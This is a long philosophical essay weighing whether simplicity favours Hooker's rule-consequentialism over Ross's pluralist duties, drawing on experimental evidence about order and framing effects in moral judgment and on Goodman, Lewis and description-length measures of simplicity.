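Brand-Ballard suggests an analogy that might help with disagreements. Philip Kitcher, defending the view that science describes even things we cannot observe, pointed out how odd it would be if general principles became unreliable exactly where observation ends. Perhaps it would be just as odd if a moral principle that is right about clear cases failed in hard ones. But this is a claim about the reliability of moral principles, not their convenience. It also supports Ross's theory as much as Hooker's, because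 if either is right about the clear cases, both are.

### Van Fraassen on the virtues of scientific theories

Some philosophers of science also regard simplicity as a practical advantage. Bas van Fraassen defended *constructive empiricism* in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, this is the view that science aims for empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. Someone who accepts the theory of electrons can therefore expect its predictions about observable things to be correct without believing that electrons exist.

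Van Fraassen also wanted theories to be consistent and empirically strong, which roughly means that they give a lot of information about what we can observe. In a passage that Zhao quotes, he says that any other virtues "do not concern the relation between the theory and the world". For van Fraassen, these other virtues concern how useful a theory is, so they are reasons to use it but not to believe it.

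If we treat verdicts as the counterpart of observations, accepting a moral theory would mean believing its verdicts and leaving open whether it is right about what makes acts wrong. Thomas and Brand-Ballard could then both be right. Hooker's principle would give nobody a new reason to believe anything, but it could still be a better tool than Ross's list, depending on the user and the purpose. A government commission considering whether to require people to support their biological parents might prefer Hooker's question about consequences. A father explaining to his daughter why she must return a toy would probably do better with Ross's duty of fidelity.

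Kitcher and Wesley Salmon criticised van Fraassen's related claim that explanation is also a practical matter. They argue that unless van Fraassen limits what can count as an explanation, anything can explain anything. If he does limit it, they think, he must admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides agreeing with observation. That admission would defeat the general claim that all virtues beyond strength and fit are practical. Simplicity could still be merely practical, unless simpler theories always explained more.

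### Zhao on people who deny moral truths

Moral realists who find Hooker's principle convenient can also ask whether it is true. *Anti-realists*, as Zhao uses the word, deny that there are moral truths in any demanding sense. Some are *error theorists*, who think moral claims always presuppose something false. Others are *non-cognitivists*, who think moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe facts. Zhao argues that anti-realists may have no justification for radical moral theorizing, which overrides many ordinary verdicts for the sake of simplicity and depth.

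Non-cognitivists cannot simply borrow the argument that our duties would be less of a coincidence if one principle lay behind them, because that argument is about which theory is more likely to match the facts. Some non-cognitivists, called *quasi-realists*, may still try to use it. On their view, to say "it is true that injuring people is wrong" is just to say that injuring people is wrong, so they can talk of moral truth without believing in moral facts. They could also talk of how probable our duties are given one principle or several.

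Zhao doubts that quasi-realists can make sense of such probabilities. He relies on Michael Smith's point that attitudes such as disapproval vary only in strength. A person who thinks murder worse than theft disapproves of it more strongly. But she may be equally sure that both are wrong, so the strength of her disapproval can't also represent how sure she is. Nicholas Makins suggests that being sure is a matter of not having mixed feelings. Zhao replies that the argument from coincidence also requires degrees of certainty about one moral claim *given* another, and some reason why these degrees should obey Bayes' rule. He thinks it unclear that mixed feelings can provide either. He doesn't claim to have shown that quasi-realists must fail, and if they solved these problems, they could use the argument as freely as realists do.

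Alternatively, anti-realists may say that they want a simple theory because it is easier to use. Ordinary morality can be inconvenient. Zhao mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's famous example of a student who felt bound both to join the French resistance and to stay at home with his ageing mother, and had no way to decide between them. People also contradict themselves. They tend to regard a policy as safe when told it has a 90% chance of success, but regard the same policy as risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure.

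Zhao's first reply is that ease of use is the wrong kind of reason for a moral verdict. If someone thinks it permissible to kill one person to save five, the ease of using the theory behind that belief gives it no support. This is convincing about single verdicts, but convenience can be a good reason for a shared rule, and the rule can then settle what people ought to do. It makes sense for a country to have a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and once it has one, drivers have a serious moral reason to follow it. An anti-realist could therefore use convenience to defend a set of rules for everyone without using it to defend each verdict directly.

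His second objection is that nobody knows how much fit to give up for greater ease. A realist can measure both by how much they raise or lower the probability that a theory is true. Suppose an anti-realist finds a theory that halves decision time but contradicts 4 of 40 accepted verdicts. She has no such measure to tell whether saving the time is worth losing the verdicts. She could reply that people often make such choices without a formula, for example when weighing a shorter journey to work against a bigger flat. But someone choosing a flat only has to satisfy herself, whereas the anti-realist would have to explain why other people should accept her way of weighing verdicts against time. Zhao concludes that the argument from convenience is compatible with simplicity serving only as a tie-breaker. Hooker claims no more than that, so this objection does not affect Brand-Ballard's defence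 of him.

Zhao's most fully developed objection is that ordinary moral judgment is already easy. Psychologists attribute most of it to quick, unconscious and emotional processes, often called System 1, and people in familiar situations rarely need to work anything out. But these processes are complicated. The vast majority of people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but philosophers disagree about whether this is because pushing him would use him as a means, start a new threat, or be a physical assault. A full statement of ordinary morality might therefore be very long, even though people apply it easily.

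Utilitarianism has a short principle, but applying it may require comparing the consequences of many different acts. Chess is similar, since its aim takes one sentence to state but finding the best move can take an hour. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have accepted this and advised people to follow everyday rules instead of calculating. So a moral theory with few principles is not necessarily easy to use.

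This is a strong objection to replacing everyday judgment with a simple theory, but Brand-Ballard does not propose that. He claims that a single principle has an advantage in disputes about derived duties, where quick judgments often conflict. Whether a single principle saves effort there is still uncertain, because Hooker's principle also requires people to estimate consequences.

### Fairness and taste

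Anti-realists might also have a *moral* reason for wanting few principles. Kagan rejects what he calls "dangling distinctions", which seem to matter morally although nothing more general explains why. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, but this match does not justify the distinction. Zhao suggests that someone could defend Kagan's rule as a matter of fairness. If Tom and Jane each break a promise to a friend, it is unfair to judge Tom more harshly without a reason. A strict version of the rule would remove many principles from a pluralist theory such as Ross's, which gives no deeper reason why promises or past services matter.

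But people do not treat all unexplained distinctions alike. Most people will still think that the difference between drowning someone and failing to rescue them matters after learning that nothing more general explains it. Zhao adds that every justification has to stop somewhere, as Kagan accepts. Kagan's own consequentialism stops at the distinction between producing the most good and producing less. If one unexplained distinction is allowed, fairness alone does not seem to rule out seven. A critic of Ross would need another reason to prefer one, and Zhao suspects that this reason would be simplicity, which the argument was supposed to justify.

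Finally, anti-realists can say that they just like unified theories. Jonathan Bennett, who is not a realist, explained his pursuit of general principles by his wish "to be whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao observes that a taste is hard to criticise but gives nobody else a reason to share the theory. He also thinks it would be wrong to judge other people by it. He adapts David Enoch's principle that when preferences about a shared matter conflict, we should look for an impartial solution instead of insisting on our own. If all your friends want to go to the park together and you want to watch a film together, you should not insist on the film. Similarly, someone whose love of simplicity has made them a utilitarian should not condemn others for refusing to kill one person to save five.

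Again, this is less of a problem when two theories give the same verdicts. Someone who prefers Hooker's theory to Ross's as a matter of taste won't blame anyone a pluralist would excuse. But if Hooker's principle requires people to support the parents who gave them up and Ross's list does not, those who chose Hooker's theory because they liked its unity would have to explain to the people they blame why their taste should matter.

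### Rules that everyone has to learn

A society's moral rules do little good unless people learn them, and complicated rules are harder to learn. This is a moral argument for simplicity as well as a practical one, because the burden falls on every parent, teacher and child. In an example from Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fairly simple Code A has an expected value of n once people have accepted it, and the more complicated and demanding Code B has an expected value of n + 5. Subtracting the burden of getting people to internalise each code, which is 1 for A and 7 for B, leaves n − 1 for A and n − 2 for B, so A is the better code.

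The result depends on how hard the rules are to teach. If better schools cut the burden of teaching B from 7 to 5, its total would rise to n, and it would be the better code. Hooker counts only the burden of teaching children who do not yet have a moral code. He leaves out the burden of getting adults to abandon rules they already accept, because otherwise a society's attachment to sexist rules would count as a reason to keep them. He accepts that additional or more complicated rules can bring benefits, and claims only that at some point the burden of teaching another rule outweighs the good it would do.

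Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, reaches a limit on complexity in a different way, by asking what conditions any acceptable moral principles must meet. One is that they hold for everyone, and he assumes that everyone can understand them and use them in deciding what to do. This, he says, puts "an upper bound of sorts" on how complex they can be. Another condition is *publicity*, which means that people must choose principles on the assumption that everyone will know about them. Rawls finds this idea in Kant and in Kurt Baier's requirement that moral rules be teachable to everyone. This limit on complexity is loose. Rawls says that his conditions together rule out several forms of egoism but none of the traditional conceptions of justice, so they do not single out theories with one basic principle.

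Some utilitarians reject publicity, the idea that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism might sometimes have to be kept secret, and that this need not be unjust. If he was right, the correct principles could be too complicated or too dangerous to teach, and this would affect only what people should say in public. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer attacked Hooker's theory on this point, and Hooker defended publicity in his reply, *Publicity in morality*.

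Even if Hooker and Rawls are right about publicity, a simple *code* for people to live by is different from a simple *theory* of why that code is right. Utilitarianism is a simple theory, but most of its defenders recommend a code with separate rules about promises, theft, lying and family. A pluralist might think the basic duties have hundreds of exceptions and still recommend that parents teach their children eight short rules. The difficulty of teaching a long code gives both utilitarians and pluralists a reason to keep it short. But it doesn't help us choose between Hooker's theory and Ross's, because the two would have people learn nearly the same rules.

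Rawls's conditions go further because he applies them to first principles as well as everyday rules. If ordinary people must be able to understand and use the basic principles, a theory can fail by being too hard to use. But seven short duties may be easier to use than Hooker's one principle, which requires people to estimate the expected value of a whole code.

Hooker's theory does allow the difficulty of teaching a rule to affect which acts are wrong. He compares it with *act-consequentialism*, on which an act is wrong if some alternative would have better consequences. Act-consequentialists usually tell people to follow ordinary rules, such as the rule against lying. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and nobody could find out if you lied. You follow the rule and tell the truth, which annoys your boss and does no good. Your answer was wrong by the act-consequentialist's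 standard, although you decided in the way the theory recommends. This conflict doesn't arise in Hooker's theory, because the best code both tells people how to decide and determines which acts are wrong.

As a result, Hooker and Ross can disagree about an exception that is too subtle to teach. Suppose it would be good for people to break promises in some rare and complicated circumstances, but the burden of teaching everyone to recognise them would outweigh the benefit. The best code would then leave the exception out, and Hooker's theory would imply that breaking a promise in those circumstances is wrong, unless keeping it would lead to disaster. Ross could say that breaking the promise is right, and that parents still have good reason to teach their children the simpler rule. In Hooker's theory, the burden of teaching the exception is part of what makes the act wrong, so it is not a reason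 of the wrong kind, which is what Zhao objected to. But this is true only if Hooker is right that the best code determines which acts are wrong, which Ross denied.

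## How often case verdicts are wrong, and whether the errors are random

A utilitarian who asks people to give up their verdict about Ross's 1,001 units of good has to show that such verdicts are often mistaken. Nobody can check a verdict directly against the moral facts, but psychologists can test whether people change their verdicts when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the questions. If someone calls the same act wrong on Monday and permissible on Tuesday, one of the two verdicts is mistaken. How much such findings help the utilitarian depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same ones.

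### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose each of 25 philosophers has a 20% chance of misjudging any case. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about only one case in roughly 2,700. If they all rely on the same misleading habit of thought, the majority will be wrong about one case in five. Williamson similarly argues that philosophers as a profession seldom adopt one person's odd verdict, because others do not find it persuasive, but that their agreement does not protect them from a mistake nearly everyone makes.

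Complexity penalties such as AIC and BIC have the same weakness, as the clause about husbands showed in the example of Kant's principle.

Using only verdicts that most philosophers accept also removes many scattered mistakes before anyone compares theories. The remaining errors will mostly be shared, and simplicity protects least against shared errors. The argument from overfitting is therefore stronger for one person's untested intuitions than for these verdicts.

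### Order effects among philosophers

A philosopher and a psychologist, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training makes moral verdicts more stable. One pair of cases adapted the trolley problem to a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone turns it away from five people and towards one. In Push, someone shoves a person in front of it to save the five. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many people gave the two acts the same rating:

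| Group | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to judge Switch more harshly. The order of the cases has much less effect on verdicts about Push. Order affected philosophers, including the 91 with a PhD and competence in ethics, at least as much as it affected everyone else.

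The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. The Doctrine of the Double Effect, a common explanation of why Push seems worse than Switch, holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of two pairs of cases favoured the doctrine, 70% accepted it, compared with 28% when the order of both pairs went against it. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers are often good at finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

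*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The order of the cases still affected the answers, and 24% of those who saw Switch first rated it the same as Push, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. The delay did not reduce the effect, and neither did specialising in ethics or claiming a stable opinion about such cases.

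The same participants judged a story in which a disease will kill 800 people if nothing is done. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some people read the same outcomes described as deaths, and others read a similar story about a nuclear accident. In the first story they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

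This time the order of the cases made little difference to how many philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect: 59% did when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The evidence that irrelevant factors change people's *principles* is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change verdicts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other studies have since confirmed the finding about philosophers' verdicts.

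Schwitzgebel (2015) replied to published criticism from Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood. They had pointed out that people may learn something from one case that reasonably changes how they see the next, and that order also affects perception, yet nobody concludes that we should distrust our eyes. Schwitzgebel answered that experts are unlikely to learn much from cases they already know. He agreed that the size of the order effect is what matters, and estimated that it affected about 10 to 20% of opinions in the cases he had tested.

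Regina Rini argued that a philosopher who has taught a case for years should just remember their usual answer. Philosophers who were affected by the order of the cases may therefore have had no settled opinion, which is harmless if they don't base theories on these verdicts. The larger study partly tested this idea, and people who said their opinions were stable were no less affected. But Rini replied that academics may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, so the question about stability may not have identified those who really had stable opinions.

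An order effect could also become a shared error if a whole profession learns its cases in the same order. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the body of the one person on that track did not stop it. Many philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley. In a 2008 article, which he quoted in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog, Michael Otsuka suggested that they may think so because Thomson introduced the case alongside the ordinary trolley case. When he showed students a version of Loop after a case like Push, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had looked briefly at published papers and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions. Otsuka's suggestion remains a conjecture, but if he is right,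 experts who seem to have agreed independently may share a verdict because of an accident of history.

### How many verdicts change

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimates how many verdicts depend on a *frame*, meaning the wording of a case or the order in which cases are presented. In one experiment she discusses, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Of the people who first read a version in which Kathy is a stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse when she was a friend. Of those who read the versions in the opposite order, only 66% did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. She averages such figures over the studies that found an effect and estimates that about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under a different frame. She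 thinks this may be reliable enough for people to trust their verdicts until they find a reason not to.

People whose verdict depends on the frame must be wrong under one of the frames. If they make up 20% of the total and both frames are equally common, framing alone produces an error rate of about 10%. Verdicts that stay the same under both frames can also be wrong.

This figure can go into Beckstead's calculation, in which a simple theory starts out ten times as probable as a complex one but conflicts with four accepted verdicts. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the four verdicts multiply the odds in favour of the complex theory by 9⁴, or 6,561, making it far more probable than the simple one. If the four verdicts come from one source and are either all right or all wrong, they multiply the odds by only 9, and the simple theory remains slightly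 more probable. A 10% error rate therefore does little to help simple theories unless the errors are shared.

The true error rate could be higher than 10%, because the difference between two groups shows only the net change. If 30 people in every 100 would change their verdict in one direction and 8 in the other, the groups would differ by 22 points, although 38 people's verdicts depended on the frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers therefore need to test the same people under both frames. Their own such study strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

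*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), the largest survey of the evidence, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Researchers described the same options either positively, as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If half of people approved of an act under one wording, an effect of this size would mean that roughly 70% approved under the other. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because they were never published. After a statistical correction for this, the effect fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a shift from 50% to roughly 60%.

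McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggested, and criticise her for leaving out many published studies. But more than four-fifths of their results came from the disease story or variations on it. Demaree-Cotton left out the original disease experiment deliberately, because it asked people which programme they preferred, not which was morally right. The survey is good evidence that wording affects decisions about risking lives, but much weaker evidence about promises or gratitude. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold a verdict even if the verdict stays the same. This matters for Beckstead's method, which relies on people's confidence in their verdicts.

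Other researchers have repeated the same questions without changing the wording. *How stable are moral judgments?* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2022) describes a study in which people rated the same dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of the ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% changed enough to alter the verdict. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, answering the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. They changed about 10 to 18% of their answers to controversial cases.

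These changes look more like random errors than shared ones. Imperfect Cognitions reports that in the study of dilemmas, the changes tended not to last when people judged the cases a third time, and that people who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their minds. Judging a case several times or asking several people can reduce such errors, and a penalty for complexity also helps.

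Some instability may have a different cause. The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people may have several quite stable intuitions that contradict one another, and that the order of the cases affects which one comes to mind. If so, asking more people would not remove the conflict, because most of them would have the same contradictory intuitions.

None of these experiments can detect a mistake that people make consistently. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, some participants judged Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Push averaged 5.3 out of 7, where higher numbers are worse, and Drop averaged 4.5. Both acts kill one person as a means of saving five, and they differ mainly in physical contact. If contact is morally irrelevant, the difference in ratings is a shared error, and a theory could reproduce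 it with one short clause about touching the victim. If contact matters, that clause correctly identifies a moral difference. The ratings are the same either way, so deciding between the two takes a moral argument.

### Huemer's preference for abstract principles

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, accepts that many moral intuitions are unreliable but thinks people can still have moral knowledge. He is a realist who thinks all justification for moral beliefs comes from intuitions, which he defines as the way things seem on reflection before any argument. He examines four reasons for doubting intuitions: they conflict, vary between cultures, sometimes reflect personal interests or feelings, and often favour whatever would have helped our ancestors to reproduce.

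Evolution also produced our eyes, and we still trust them. Huemer answers that seeing tigers is useful only if tigers are usually there when we see them. But believing that parents must feed their children helps spread the parents' genes whether or not the duty exists, so the belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true.

Huemer concludes that people should rely on the intuitions least open to such doubts. One of his examples is the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another is that if each of two acts is wrong, it is wrong to do both. It is hard to see how culture or self-interest could have produced these formal principles. Huemer adds that biased intuitions are likely to conflict with one another and with sound ones, whereas sound intuitions should fit together. He also sketches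 how a utilitarian could use this argument to defend utilitarianism without appealing to its simplicity. Utilitarianism is consistent with all the formal principles he lists, and the utilitarian would claim that its main rivals each conflict with at least one of the most reliable intuitions.

Huemer sometimes finds the utilitarian's argument appealing, until he remembers the doctor who kills a patient for his organs. So he still trusts some case verdicts, including the verdict that torturing people for fun is wrong. Intuitionists who defend common-sense morality can accept this and ask why they should give up more verdicts. Demaree-Cotton notes that order effects appear in some trolley cases and hardly at all in others, such as Push. In studies outside ethics, framing had less effect on strongly held attitudes. She expects the same of everyday moral questions, though she says researchers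 still need to test this. If she is right, people can set aside their verdicts about Loop without doubting that promises matter.

The intuitionist can add that abstract principles rest on intuitions too. Huemer himself notes that philosophers who call distance irrelevant to the duty to help are relying on an intuition about distance. He also gives a good example of a false abstract intuition, though he uses it to make a different point. The principle that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it seems obvious, but it leads to a contradiction when the condition is "being a set that is not a member of itself".

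Huemer's principle about doing two wrong things may need repair as well. Suppose either of two drugs would kill a patient on its own, but together they would cure him. It seems wrong to give either drug alone, but right to give both. A defender can say that giving the first drug is not wrong if the doctor will also give the second, and rewrite the principle to allow for this. The defender is then revising the principle to fit a verdict about a case, as people normally do with less abstract principles.

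Formal principles are also too weak to replace case verdicts. The theory that everyone should produce as much misery as possible satisfies both principles above, and it is as simple as utilitarianism, so simplicity cannot rule it out either. To reject it, people need a more substantive conviction, such as that suffering is bad.

Huemer's view is less of a problem for Ross than it might seem, since Ross too was surest of general principles and regarded his verdicts about conflicting duties as only probable. Huemer's argument about evolution is a more serious problem for him. A critic could say that returning favours helped our ancestors cooperate, so people would feel bound by gratitude whether or not it was a duty. But it may be equally possible to give an evolutionary explanation of the concern for other people's welfare on which utilitarians rely.

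### Adding up reasons

Williamson looks for shared errors in the way people think. One example in *Heuristics* (Williamson 2023), another draft chapter of his book, is the habit of adding up reasons like weights on a pair of scales. This usually works well enough, but he describes a case in which it fails.

Someone draws a number at random from 1 to 12, and you win $100 if you correctly guess whether it is even or odd. A reliable informant tells you that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7. Three of the four are even, so this is a good reason to guess "even". Another reliable informant tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which is also a good reason to guess "even". But together they tell you that the number is 7, so the two good reasons to guess "even" combine into a conclusive reason to guess "odd".

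Someone might defend the scales by saying that once you have heard both informants, each statement becomes a reason to guess "odd". Williamson replies that this makes the scales useless, because you need another method to work out which pan each reason belongs in. This defence is also very close to Dancy's view that a reason can change sides when circumstances change, so Ross could not accept it for his basic duties.

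Ross could object that the informants' statements are evidence about a number, whereas a promise is part of what makes an act right, and that evidence can combine in surprising ways even if promises don't. But Williamson also has a moral example, which he connects with Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on discrimination. A court that set a black woman's compensation by adding the weight of discrimination against black people to the weight of discrimination against women could sometimes do her a serious injustice, because the harm may differ from the sum of the two.

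Experiments comparing groups of people may not reveal a mistake of this kind. Williamson suspects that many heuristics are nearly universal, so philosophers and non-philosophers of every culture would make the same errors. He does not think this justifies general scepticism, since vision also relies on heuristics that cause illusions, and scientists have learned to correct for the illusions. He leaves it to psychologists to find out which heuristics people use, and says that adding up reasons may usually give the right answer in realistic cases.

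Suppose, though, that people judge conflicts of duty by adding up weights, but the duties don't actually combine that way. The verdicts would then follow a simple additive pattern because of how people think. A theory that gave each duty a fixed weight would be simple and fit those verdicts well. It would even predict verdicts that its author had set aside to test it, since people would have reached those by adding too.

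Williamson hopes that correcting for heuristics will often lead to simpler theories, because philosophers may have abandoned simple, true theories over misleading counterexamples. In this case, the correction would make the theory more complicated. An additive version of Ross's theory needs seven weights, one for each duty. If any two duties could affect each other's weight, it would need up to 21 more.

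## Whether the simplicity of a moral theory can be measured

Hooker and most of his critics assume that his theory is simpler than Ross's because it has one basic principle and Ross's has seven. But a theory can also be simple by having few basic concepts, few qualifying clauses, or few steps between the facts of a case and a verdict. These counts often rank theories differently, and most of them depend on how a theory is worded.

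### Four ways of counting

Even the number of Ross's principles varies from one account to another. Ross began with seven and cut the list to five, while *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* counts six. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Phillips thinks the best version of Ross's theory drops the duty not to injure people, which would leave four.

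Ross's original list of seven duties uses at least eight basic concepts: promise, wrongful act, service, merit, pleasure, virtue, intelligence and injury. Hooker's principle uses about as many: rule, internalisation, well-being, probability, being worse off, generation, overwhelming majority and conventional morality. Ross adds two qualifications, that a weightier duty can outweigh any other and that the duty not to injure people is more stringent than the duty to help them. Hooker adds five: the overwhelming majority, each new generation, priority for the worst off, the costs of internalisation, and the use of conventional morality to settle ties.

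The number of steps a theory requires depends on the question. Brand-Ballard's example is whether adopted people have a duty to support their biological parents. A follower of Ross checks seven duties and then weighs any reasons found, which makes eight steps. A follower of Hooker compares a code that contains the duty with one that does not. If each code has only three possible outcomes, finding the value and probability of each outcome and multiplying them takes nine steps per code. Adding the results makes ten, and comparing the two codes brings the total to 21.

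| Count | Ross | Hooker |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | 7 | 1 |
| Basic concepts | 8 | 8 |
| Qualifying clauses | 2 | 5 |
| Steps to a verdict about biological parents | 8 | 21 |

A critic could dispute most of these figures. Everyone needs probability to make decisions, so perhaps it should not count against Hooker. Weighing counts as a single step only because Ross gave no method for it. But no reasonable correction would make Hooker's theory simpler on all four measures, and nobody has a rule for combining them.

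The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sober found a similar difficulty in psychology. Psychological egoists think that people ultimately want only their own good. They need fewer kinds of ultimate desire than their opponents, but they have to attribute to people more beliefs about what causes what. Their opponents can explain why a father feeds his daughter with one desire, that she be well. Egoists have to add that he expects her being well to make him feel better. Hooker likewise uses fewer moral principles but relies on more claims about the effects of rules.

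The number of steps is also a poor guide to how hard a theory is for people to use. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues from research on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn and process.

Hooker's tie-break also makes the simplicity of his theory hard to measure. It adds only one clause to his principle, but nobody can apply that clause without knowing the rules of conventional morality, which include Ross's duties and many more. Hooker could reply that conventional morality is a fact about society that people can look up. The advice to take an umbrella when rain is forecast is simple even though weather forecasting is complicated. This reply is fair when ties are rare. But Hooker also tells people to keep to conventional morality when they cannot tell which code is best, and if that happens often,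 much of the content of his theory comes from the list he hoped to explain.

### One word for seven duties

The number of principles in a theory also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. We could define a *breach* as an act that breaks a promise, leaves one's own wrong unrepaired, ignores a past service, upsets a deserved distribution of happiness, neglects other people's good, neglects one's own improvement, or injures someone. Ross's whole theory would then fit into one principle: being a breach, once or several times over, always counts against an act.

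The objection that "breach" is only a list in disguise is harder to sustain than it looks, as an example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. He invented the word "grue" for green things that are examined before a certain date and blue things that are not. "Bleen" swaps the colours. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. But someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as the word for grue things that are examined before the date and bleen things that are not, so to them "green" would look artificial. In the same way, a person who had learned "breach" as a basic word might define a broken promise as a breach of a particular kind.

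Goodman tried to measure simplicity by giving each set of basic terms a complexity score. One difficulty, which he noted in *An improvement in the theory of simplicity*, was that a single term relating four things can replace two terms that each relate two. For example, "x promised something to y" and "z injured w" could be replaced by one relation that holds among four people when the first promised something to the second and the third injured the fourth. Suppes (1956), in *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity*, described a more general result by the logician Alfred Tarski, that for a wide class of theories one term relating two things is enough. It follows that the Goodman scores of two interchangeable versions of a theory can differ by any amount. Suppes added that nobody in practice wants to base a theory on such odd terms.

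David Lewis pointed out in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that any theory, however complicated, can be stated as a single axiom. Let F be a word that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. The axiom is then "everything is F". Lewis thought that some properties are more *natural* than others, in that they mark real similarities between things, and that people should compare theories only when the basic words in each stand for perfectly natural properties. He admitted that it was still an "unsolved and difficult problem" to say what makes one statement of a theory simpler than another.

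The metaphysician Ted Sider has endorsed this approach. But according to Williamson, Sider also thinks that simplicity is a virtue only in the most fundamental theories of physics and metaphysics. If Sider is right, and moral principles are not fundamental in that sense, the simplicity of Hooker's theory is no reason to prefer it. Williamson replies that geologists, economists and even detectives prefer simple explanations, and have good reason to.

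### What would make a moral word natural

Lewis's examples of natural properties include the colours of quarks, and no moral theory refers to properties like that. But he allowed that naturalness comes in degrees, and he described two features that reduce it. A property may be *disjunctive*, meaning that very different things can have it, or *extrinsic*, meaning that whether something has it depends on what happens elsewhere. Being a breach is disjunctive, but the property that makes acts wrong in Hooker's theory is extremely extrinsic. Whether the best code forbids an act depends on how billions of people, over generations, would behave if they internalised that code, whereas whether someone has made a promise depends mainly on one past exchange. By Lewis's standards, then, Ross's basic terms may refer to more natural properties than Hooker's principle does.

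Lewis also observed that physicists discover laws and natural properties together, because they accept new properties when they can't state satisfactory laws without them. Ethicists could likewise treat a concept as natural if the best moral theory uses it. But they would be arguing in a circle if they then used naturalness to work out which theory is simplest and counted its simplicity as a reason for calling it the best.

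*Logically Simple Properties and Relations* proposes replacing natural properties with logically simple ones, partly because philosophers can analyse logical simplicity instead of treating it as primitive. Anyone who used this idea in ethics would still have to determine whether being a promise, or being good for someone, is logically simple.

A more practical test is whether people who learn a word from some of the things it covers can apply it to the rest. Someone who learned "breach" only from broken promises and ingratitude could not guess that it also covers neglecting one's own education. But someone who learned that the best code forbids those acts could work out whether it also forbids neglecting one's education. So this test favours Hooker's principle over the one about breaches, but not over Ross's original list, because people also learn "promise" and "injury" from a few examples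 and apply them to new ones.

### The shortest statement of a theory

Statisticians sometimes avoid counting principles or parameters and instead ask how long it takes to write everything down. Under the criterion of *minimum description length*, the best theory is the one with the lowest total of

length of the theory + length of the list of its exceptions

The unit of length is the *bit*, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In the invented example from the discussion of overfitting, Theory A misses 6 of 40 accepted verdicts and the more complex Theory B misses 2. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose 6 cases out of 40, so it takes log₂ 3,838,380, or about 21.9 bits, to specify which six A gets wrong. There are 780 ways to choose 2, so specifying B's exceptions takes 9.6 bits. B saves about 12 bits on exceptions, so it is better only if stating it takes less than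 12 bits more than stating A. If the writer chooses each word from a fixed list of 1,024, each word takes 10 bits, so B can be only one word longer than A. With 400 verdicts and the same proportion of misses, B would save about 129 bits and could be twelve words longer.

By this standard, 40 verdicts are too few to justify stating any moral theory. Marking each case "right" or "wrong" takes one bit, so the complete list takes 40 bits. A plain statement of Hooker's principle, without the clauses about the worst off, internalisation costs and ties, takes about 36 words, or 360 bits. It would have to cover several hundred cases to be shorter than a list of verdicts.

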